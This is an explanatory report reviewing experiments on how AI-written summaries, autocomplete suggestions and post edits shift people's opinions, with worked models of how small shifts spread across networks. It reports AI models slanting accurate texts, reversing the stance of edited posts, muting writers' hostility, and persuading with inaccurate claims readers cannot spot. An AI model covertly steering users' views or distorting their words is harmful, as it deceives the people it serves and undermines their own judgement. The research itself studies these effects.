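By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If you picked one reader of summary A and one reader of summary B at random, a d of 0.2 would mean that the reader of A was more favourable about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 times if there were no effect.

An average also doesn't show how many readers changed their minds. The same average could result if every reader of A liked the cap slightly more, or if one in ten liked it three points more and the rest felt the same. A statistically significant effect is one that chance would seldom produce, so even a trivial difference can be significant in a very large experiment.

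### Two episodes from American history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of latent bias. The study used two events that few Americans know well. The first was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The second was a 1968 campaign by student groups calling themselves the Third World Liberation Front, who wanted courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Their campaign led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

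The 1,912 participants resembled the American population in age, education, income, politics and several other respects. Each read accounts of both events from one of four sources. One group read Wikipedia's articles, lightly edited for length. Another read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two groups, the researchers first gave GPT-4o a set of answers to survey questions, liberal for one group and conservative for the other, so that it would write from that point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

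After each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal | 0.14 |
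| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative | 0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the effect of the default version is small and the evidence for it is fragile. With about 478 people in each group, its d of 0.14 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 in either direction. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. This could be because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no effect within the groups.

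The liberal version was more convincing. It moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, whom it moved by 0.17 points. As one explanation, Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o wrote better liberal texts because they suited its own lean. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that the framing of an accurate text can change people's opinions, including those of people on the other side.

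The comparison also depends on Wikipedia, which has its own point of view. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), who evidently report on the same experiment in *Generating the Past*, write that they don't believe any source can be unbiased. In their memory test, readers of the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48). The AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read. This clarity might explain some of the default version's effect on opinion, because people who learn more about why workers went on strike may sympathize with them more. It can't explain everything, since readers of the conservative version remembered at least as much, but their opinions moved in the opposite direction.

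Two events are a narrow basis for a claim about AI and history. In a supplementary analysis, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. But they measured readers' reactions only to the strike and the student campaign, and only with a model from spring 2024.

### Four health questions on a search page

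AI Overviews reach more people than chatbots do, and they appear beside other sources that could correct them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a summary still influences readers' attitudes in that setting. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same 12 results for its topic in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

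About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary under the heading "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the 12 results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore restated in fluent prose some of what was already on the page.

Participants then rated the product or practice, said how likely they were to use it, and gave their view of a policy restricting it, all on six-point scales. The table shows how far a summary moved people towards its stance, compared with the page without a summary.

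| Outcome | Summary of benefits (d) | Summary of harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09, not significant | 0.21 |
| View of the policy | 0.04, not significant | 0.23 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced all three outcomes, but for intentions and policy, only the summaries of harms had a significant effect on their own. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant, so the experiment doesn't establish whether warnings are more persuasive than recommendations. They may be, and participants did rate the warnings as more useful.

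The effects on attitudes add up when people see opposite summaries. People who read about benefits and people who read about harms ended up 0.77 points apart on the six-point scale, or about half a standard deviation, even though both groups saw the same search results beneath the summaries. The two Eastmere summaries differ in the same way.

A summary of harms changed readers' attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17). Position made no significant difference for summaries of benefits, or for intentions or policy views. Evidently, even a summary halfway down the page can have some influence.

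People who knew little about the subject and people who trusted AI were the most affected, though mainly by summaries of benefits. Each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, about half the average effect. Each extra point of trust in AI increased it by 0.25. Participants reported their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced their answers. For summaries of harms, familiarity made little difference, but people who trusted AI changed their intentions and policy views more.

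The set-up probably exaggerates some effects and misses others. Participants couldn't click on results, the sources had invented names, and half of the participants finished in less than four minutes and 34 seconds. Most importantly, the researchers had asked for one-sided summaries, so the experiment shows what a slanted Overview could do, but not how slanted Google's Overviews are. It also didn't test summaries written by people, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

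Political opinions may be harder to move than opinions about sweeteners. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people both a search page with an AI overview and an AI-generated podcast on the same subject. Opinions changed significantly more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, gun control and immigration. Because everyone received both, the study can't isolate the effect of the overview, but it suggests caution about applying results from health topics to elections.

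### Reviews that turned positive

The largest effect comes from a shopping experiment. Alessa and colleagues, who studied how summaries change the framing of product reviews, report that people were "32% more likely to purchase the same product" after reading an AI summary instead of the original review. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the exact figures as 83.7 per cent for the summary and 52.3 per cent for the original. The gap is about 31 percentage points, or 32 if both figures are rounded first. In relative terms, people were 60 per cent more likely to choose the product, so the published wording understates the result.

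The experiment had only 70 participants, and the researchers chose the material for its extreme changes in framing. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they used only summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. It would be surprising if such changes had made no difference to what readers bought.

Such summaries are also rare. The first version of Alessa and colleagues' paper gives the direction of every change for four models, and only about 4 per cent of review summaries became positive in this way. If a 31-point effect occurs in 4 per cent of summaries, the average effect across all summaries is about 1.2 points, before subtracting the effect of the more common summaries that play down praise.

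However, the direction may depend on the product. *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) discusses a study by Quan and Shen in which AI summaries for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor were more positive than the guests' reviews. Holtz considers the result striking but warns against generalising from one set of reviews and one summarising model.

According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell, so 52 per cent is about what chance would produce. The experiment measured which rival people preferred, not whether they would have bought the product at all. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more for a product after reading its positive summary, which is a much less dramatic figure and perhaps a better guide to how strongly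 they felt.

The statistical test makes the main result look more certain than it is. Its chi-squared value was 78, which is impossible in a comparison of this type with only 70 independent observations. The test must have counted every choice separately, although choices by the same person tend to be alike. A gap this wide would probably still be significant under a stricter test. But the result applies to summaries that reverse a review's verdict, and Alessa and colleagues told the reviewers that they don't know how often such changes alter behaviour in practice.

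### Chatbots that try to persuade

Experiments with chatbots meant to persuade people give an idea of how large the effects of AI text can become, though summaries usually aren't meant to change anyone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes.

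Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation, which is closer to reading a summary. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than its written message did, or 41 per cent more, so the message alone must have moved them by about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5 give almost the same result.

The next table gives each experiment's effects as percentages of that experiment's scale. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in their topics, their participants and what the control group saw.

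| What people read or did | Average shift, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Read GPT-4o's default history summaries instead of Wikipedia | 2.5% |
| Read its deliberately conservative version | 3% |
| Read its deliberately liberal version | 5% |
| Saw a one-sided AI summary on a search page | 8% |
| Read a 200-word message written to persuade | 7% |
| Talked to a leading model of 2024–25 that was trying to persuade them | 9–12% |
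| Talked to a leading model of 2025–26 that was trying to persuade them | 14% |

The last row comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the main comparison with people, these models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

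Both teams attribute most of the models' success to the amount of information the models provide. In the earlier study, each additional factual claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, while adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point. In the later study, the researchers limited some models to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and these models were no more persuasive than the debaters. A browser summary or an AI Overview makes far fewer claims than an unrestricted chatbot, and the claims in a default summary usually aren't all chosen to support one side. That may be why the default history summaries had the smallest effect in the table.

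Persuasion depended on the number of claims, whether or not they were true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. In the earlier study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So readers can't be relied on to discount the weaker claims in a summary, at least on subjects they know little about.

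Chatbots can also persuade without appearing to argue for anything. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who discussed political questions with models with a partisan bias moved towards the model's side, even when it was the opposite of their own. This supports the finding from the liberal history summaries that people don't simply reject a slant they disagree with.

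### How long the effect lasts

The experiments on history, search pages and reviews measured people's reactions in the same session, usually minutes after reading the text. The evidence about later effects comes from experiments with persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

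In the later study, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is the longest yet for a study of this kind.

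If the effect of a summary faded at the same rate, the 0.1-point shift from the default history texts would shrink to about 0.04 points after a month and to little more than 0.01 points after ten months. No experiment of ordinary size could detect shifts that small. The effect might also fade faster, because reading a short text takes less effort than a ten-minute discussion.

However, someone who often asks the same chatbot about housing may meet the same framing again before the effect of the previous answer has worn off. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, and it is open for summaries too. Repetition might sustain a small effect, increase it, or lead people to ignore the source. How much such effects could matter across a population depends heavily on which of these happens.

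Participants in short experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In the chatbot study, the effect was still present ten months later, when participants were unlikely to still be doing this, so at least part of the change must have been real. The summary experiments had no comparable follow-up to check for this.

### Assigned texts and older models

People choose what to look up, usually for a reason, but in the experiments researchers chose both the subject and the text. A parent who searches for the risks of raw milk may read more carefully than someone paid a dollar to look at a mock page, and may also have a firmer opinion. Shu and colleagues also excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on any account, whereas many people scroll past an Overview without reading it.

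The choice of models is another problem. GPT-4o wrote the texts in both the history and the search experiments, and the reviews experiment used small or old models. Only the research on deliberate persuasion tested the latest systems. Today's chatbots differ greatly in how far they lean to one side on political questions, so a result for GPT-4o doesn't necessarily apply to the others. A model that nearly always gives both sides, as Gemini did in the Washington Post's test, might have no measurable effect on the direction of people's opinions.

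These experiments also mostly test what happens when a model adds slant, but in an audit of real summaries, Xia and colleagues found that browsers removed a political lean from news articles much more often than they added one. None of the experiments gave one group a partisan article and another group its toned-down summary, so they can't show whether readers of the summary end up with more moderate views, less interest in the subject, or the same opinion as everyone else.

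### Do labels help?

Labels are the simplest remedy, and many products already have them, but the evidence that they protect readers' opinions is weak. In the search experiment, the summaries shifted attitudes even though they were clearly headed "AI Overview". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated "has not been found to reduce their persuasive impact".

Karell and colleagues told half of their participants whether a person or an AI had written the history texts. Readers of the AI summaries remembered them about equally well whether or not they were told. This should reassure anyone who worries that a label puts people off learning, but it also suggests that people didn't read the labelled text very differently.

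A label can still affect what people do. Holtz describes a long field experiment by Choi and colleagues on an Asian car-sales website. When the site labelled balanced summaries of customer reviews as AI-generated, shoppers showed more interest at first but bought less often than shoppers who saw the same summaries unlabelled. Holtz cautions that the experiment compared many versions at once, which makes chance findings more likely, and that the analysis may not fully account for related observations. Buying a car is a more serious decision than answering a survey, so people may have been more careful about a source they distrusted.

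Knowing about AI doesn't seem to protect people much either. Fisher and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were slightly less influenced by the partisan chatbots, but the relationship was weak. Wang and colleagues found no effect of AI literacy on how far opinions changed.

Readers who see an "AI-generated" label learn who wrote the summary, but not which way it leans or what it omits, which makes these results less surprising. A reader of Summary A would need to know that the economists also expected the city to lose 5 per cent of its rental flats. A notice with that kind of information might work better than a general label, but none of these experiments tested one.

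## What happens when a model edits what people write to each other?

People also use AI to complete their sentences, draft their replies and polish their posts when they write to one another. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. If a tenant in Eastmere asks a chatbot to improve a post about the rent cap, the neighbours will take the result for the tenant's own opinion. A slant in the edit could influence the tenant, the neighbours and eventually people who have never used the tool.

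### What suggestions do to the writer

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of these people a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what those people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

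Several members of that team, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell University, published two further experiments with a total of 2,582 participants in March 2026. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest public account in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour the tests, and could press tab to accept each one. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

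On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote unaided. They also moved further than those who read the list, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Even the 30 per cent or so who accepted no suggestions shifted. That result is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may already have differed from the control group.

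The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who received suggestions shifted towards the views in them, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

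The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, as similar ones have against misinformation, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

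Half a point is about 12 per cent of the scale's range. That is roughly the effect leading chatbots of 2024–25 had in a nine-minute conversation meant to persuade, and far more than the effect of the default history summaries. But the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided and measured opinions soon after the writing. An ordinary autocomplete would presumably have a smaller effect, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts or grows with repeated use.

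The cause is also uncertain. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall. As a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI.

### What editing does to the text

However, writing the text first doesn't protect it from a model's changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also audited Grok's explanations on X, asked nine models to edit or draft social media posts on 13 contested topics. Eight were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. The models improved tweets that people had written on six topics and turned a one-sentence argument into a post on eight, with abortion in both sets.

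The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. They used three wordings of each request, such as "Make the following post more engaging", and collected five answers to each. Five classifiers then scored the original and edited texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing them with texts whose stance was known. The editing bias is the edited text's score minus the original's. One user had guessed in a tweet that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud statement by an "unapologetically beautiful" advocate of equality, and the score for feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

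Most of the models leaned the same way on most topics. Wachter and colleagues report that edits tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to oppose the death penalty and atheism. The strength of the lean varied by model: in the tweet-editing task, Google's Gemma 3 12B had a significant bias on all six topics, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B had a significant bias only on feminism.

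To find out whether the edits simply followed the models' own opinions, the researchers asked each model to complete a sentence on each topic, such as one beginning "Regarding abortion, I believe that". Models tended to edit towards the opinions they stated, but the correlation was moderate and there were exceptions, so asking a model for its opinions is probably not enough to predict how it will edit.

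Atheism is the clearest exception. The models described it favourably when asked, but their edits made tweets less favourable to it. The published examples suggest this is because many of the tweets that count as opposed to atheism are religious messages, which the models made warmer and more devout. They did the same to some mocking tweets, turning one that said Jesus "wasn't real" into a post about how his story continues to inspire. Gemma also made tweets more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which would be strange if its bias were purely partisan. The measured bias may therefore partly reflect a preference for upbeat, inoffensive language, which favours whichever side's views are easier to express that way.

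Gemma's editing bias also moved in the expected direction when the researchers told the model that it supported conservative or liberal views.

The main analysis leaves out edits that switched a post to the opposite side of the question, because a user would be unlikely to post them. An appendix shows how common these edits were.

| Topic of the tweet | Gemma 3 12B, from for to against | Gemma 3 12B, from against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, from for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, from against to for |
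|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Some of these reversals are plain misreadings. One sarcastic tweet about cracking ice included the words "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The edited version presented thinning Arctic ice as alarming and called for climate action. Other reversals may be errors by the classifiers, which were right about only 82 per cent of the human-written tweets on feminism. A classifier could also mistake a politer attack on feminism for support. The researchers say that human judges should repeat the test. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer tweets than Gemma, so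 the problem seems smaller in at least one newer model.

Asking a model for lighter edits doesn't reliably stop it from changing the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and all in a similar direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar.

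One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When Claude Haiku edited this for grammar, it reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. However, the models also had the expert's comments on the content, which may have led them to do more than fix the grammar.

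### How the writer comes across

Readers of an edited post form an impression of its author as well as its argument. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their finished paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

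| Impression of the writer or text | Change with AI, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The changes were about half as large when the model rewrote or improved a finished paragraph as when it worked from only a rating or bullet points. All three models shifted nearly every impression in the same direction. They also made writers seem more alike, partly because editing made the biggest difference to how confident people sounded when their own text had sounded unsure.

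Writers said they didn't want to look more extreme, but they changed the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, warnings made no difference to either figure, much as in the autocomplete experiments. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. It worked better to generate several versions and choose the one that a specially trained model expected to match the writer's stance best. This cut the added extremity by 55 per cent, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. The edits that made people sound more extreme also made them sound clearer and more confident, which they liked.

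The new impression can make the argument more persuasive. In another follow-up, 7,996 people read paragraphs from the first study. The AI-assisted versions moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the versions people had written themselves. The whole advantage came from pairs in which the AI had changed the impression a lot, where the gap was 2.9 points.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side, which looks like the opposite of greater extremity. The participants chose how much to use the model, so undecided people may have relied on it more. The task also differed from that of Röttger and colleagues, whose models had to express a position the writer had already stated. Heavy users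 in the essay study could let the model choose the position. Models may well argue firmly for an opinion they are given and hedge when they aren't given one.

Editing can also hide how strongly people feel. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four open-weight models to polish messages and keep their meaning. Llama 3.1 8B changed 36 per cent of the words and word fragments. After those edits, a classifier kept only 42 per cent of its ability to rank the writers by hostility, although the topic and general sentiment barely changed. A prediction that "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. Qwen3 14B changed 10 per cent of the text and lost almost none of these signals, so polishing doesn't have to remove them.

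The classifier could therefore rank a furious tenant and a mildly annoyed one about the same. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who looks for the most hostile tenth of writers when half of them polish their messages. The moderator would find 73 per cent of the hostile writers who didn't polish and 6 per cent of those who did. A human reader might notice more than the classifier, but Chen and Chen did not test this.

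### From one edited post to a network

An edited post may influence its readers, who then write posts of their own. To work out where this leads, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model of opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Suppose that everyone in Eastmere has an opinion of the rent cap between 0 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour). In each round, people mix the opinion they started with and the opinions they perceive among their contacts:

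> xᵢ(t+1) = λ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) × Σ Wᵢⱼ × yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's starting opinion and xᵢ(t+1) is their opinion after the next round. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures stubbornness. Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to contact j, and these shares add up to 1. The opinion that j appears to hold is yⱼ. Without AI, yⱼ equals j's real opinion, xⱼ.

If a model edits the posts, the two differ. In the simplest version, every edit pulls an opinion x part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

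> y = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the proportion of the original opinion that survives, and ν is the one opinion that the model would leave unchanged. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a resident whose opinion is 0.45 is slightly against the cap, but the neighbours read a post with an opinion of 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50. This editing is mathematically equivalent to giving everyone one extra contact whose opinion is always ν.

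The average for the whole town is easy to calculate under three further conditions. A model edits everyone's posts, everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone has as much influence in total as everyone else. It then no longer matters who knows whom:

> new average = λ × starting average + (1 − λ) × (m × current average + (1 − m) × ν)

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.45 and λ is 0.3. If nobody used AI, the average would stay there. The edits shift the average post by (1 − m) × (ν − 0.45) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is the one-off bias. People give what they read a weight of 0.7, so the average opinion rises by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 in the first round, to 0.485.

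In the second round, people start from posts that already reflect this rise. Of the 0.035, a share of 0.8 survives the edit, and readers give that a weight of 0.7, so the second round adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of what the first one did. Every later round adds 56 per cent of the round before. The average goes from 0.485 to 0.505 and 0.516, and the steps eventually become too small to notice. Adding them all up gives the total shift:

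> total shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The fraction is the amplification factor, which here is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59. The total shift is 0.05 × 1.59 ≈ 0.08, so the long-run average is about 0.53. A town that would have remained slightly opposed to the cap ends up slightly in favour, although no single edit changed much.

The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.8, λ must be below about 0.44. People who are more stubborn than that reduce the bias instead of amplifying it.

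| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The result also depends on how many people use the tool. If a random 60 per cent of residents used it, the average pull on posts would fall from 0.2 to 0.12, and the long-run average would be about 0.505, just past the midpoint.

### Simulations on a real network

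Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users with almost 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits on each topic. Stubbornness varied slightly from person to person, and a randomly chosen share of users had the model edit every post. The researchers repeated each 100-round simulation 20 times.

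In the simulation of opinions on abortion, the population started out slightly opposed and remained so without AI. As the number of users whose posts were edited rose, the average opinion became more favourable. Across topics, a larger editing bias went with a larger shift in opinion in the same direction. Simulations on networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. On the Twitter network, the average opinion settled even though some individuals' opinions never did.

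When 60 per cent of users adopted the tool, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the largest ratio reported across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, so it shouldn't be read as typical. Shifts were larger when people were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the smaller side. In the simple formula, the factor can't exceed 2.33 when λ is 0.3, however gentle the edits are. A factor of 8.9 requires a λ of about 0.1, which would mean people give nine times as much weight to what they see on the network as to the opinion they arrived with. If the one-off bias is tiny, the long-run shift can be small even when the ratio is high.

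### Are the assumptions realistic?

The averaging rule has some support. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite tests of the original model in experiments and on real data, including book club discussions and the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But book club members listen to one another at length, while people on social media scroll past most of what they see and may never reply. The right value of λ for a feed is unknown, and the table above shows how much the results depend on it.

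Users in the simulations accept every edit without reading it. Röttger and colleagues' writers came close to this, leaving 77 per cent of the AI paragraphs untouched. However, they had little at stake, and in about one case in six they clearly preferred their own version. People posting under their own names, in front of colleagues, may be more careful.

The assumption of fixed adopters is harder to defend. In the main simulations, the same people use the same model for every post. LinkedIn had a tool like the one the editing experiment imitates, but removed it at the end of July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that LinkedIn replaced it with a proofreader meant to correct posts without changing the user's voice. Users can still paste a draft into a chatbot. Pangram, an AI-text detection company, classified 40 per cent of long LinkedIn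 posts and 30 per cent of short ones as fully AI-generated. Estimates that Chen and Chen cite put the share at about 38 per cent on Medium and Quora, which are blogging and question sites, but under 3 per cent on Reddit. All of these are below the 60 per cent in the simulations, though detectors make mistakes and can miss light editing.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which users became less stubborn when their contacts disagreed with them, and less likely to use AI as their opinions became stronger. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when opinionated users gave up the tool more readily, and less far when people gave way to their contacts more easily. Both results are contrary to what one would expect from the main model, so the size of the shift evidently depends on details of human behaviour that nobody has measured.

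The simulations include no other influences on opinion, such as news reports, election campaigns or rent increases, and nobody on the other side responds when the average starts to move. Under those conditions, a small, constant pull is bound to add up. Simulated readers also never learn to distrust polished posts. But the simulations could also understate AI's effect, because their edits change only what other people perceive, whereas the autocomplete experiments suggest that an AI model can change the writer's own opinion too.

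A round has no fixed length either, so the 0.53 in the Eastmere example could be a forecast for next month or the next decade. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform, because all the opinions in their simulations are calculated. Nobody has yet tracked a network's opinions while its members started or stopped letting a model edit their posts.

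## How much can small shifts add up to?

In the experiment on history summaries, GPT-4o's default text moved readers' opinions by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. That hardly matters for one reader, but across a billion users it could move many people from one side of an issue to the other. A short formula gives a rough estimate of how many.

### From one reader to a billion users

> people who change sides = N × e × [Φ(z + rd) − Φ(z)]

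N is the number of users, and e is the share of them who read the model's account of the issue. The effect size, d, is how far the account moves those readers at first, and r is the share of that movement that lasts.

The other two symbols describe opinion before anyone reads anything. If everyone in Eastmere stood along a scale of how much they like the rent cap, most would be near the middle and few at the extremes, which gives the bell shape of the normal curve. A cutoff on the scale separates opponents from supporters. The distance from the cutoff to the average resident, in standard deviations, is z, and Φ(z) is the share of residents who support the cap. If the town is evenly split, z is 0 and Φ(z) is 50 per cent. If 60 per cent support the cap, z is about 0.25.

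A summary that favours the cap moves all its readers towards support by rd. Most stay on the side they were on, and only those who were just short of supporting the cap switch.

If 5 per cent of one billion users read about an evenly split issue, the model has 50 million readers. Shu and colleagues measured a d of 0.14 for the default history summaries. Φ(0.14) is 0.5557, so at that d 5.57 per cent of the readers, or about 2.8 million people, switch sides. If only a quarter of the shift lasts, rd is 0.035 and Φ(0.035) is 0.5140, which leaves about 0.7 million.

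Both e and r are assumptions. The table shows how much depends on them.

| Share of users who read about the issue (e) | All of the shift lasts (r = 100%) | r = 40% | r = 25% | r = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 560,000 | 220,000 | 140,000 | 78,000 |
| 5% | 2.8 million | 1.1 million | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| 20% | 11.1 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million | 1.6 million |

Surveys give some idea of e. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that as many as 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) draws its figure from a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October, before the midterms. These percentages cover all election issues combined, so 5 per cent is high for a single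 issue, but they leave out AI Overviews.

The table's values of 40 and 14 per cent for r are roughly the shares of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining after one month and after ten, with chatbots that were trying to persuade people. A quarter is therefore a guess at what might remain after a few months. Other experiments have had different results. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), most of the warmth that Democrats had gained towards Republicans in a five-minute chat faded within a week.

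The starting split matters less unless it is very lopsided. If only 30 per cent of people held the view the model favours, the 2.8 million would fall to 2.5 million, and at 10 per cent to 1.3 million, because fewer people would be near the dividing line between the two views.

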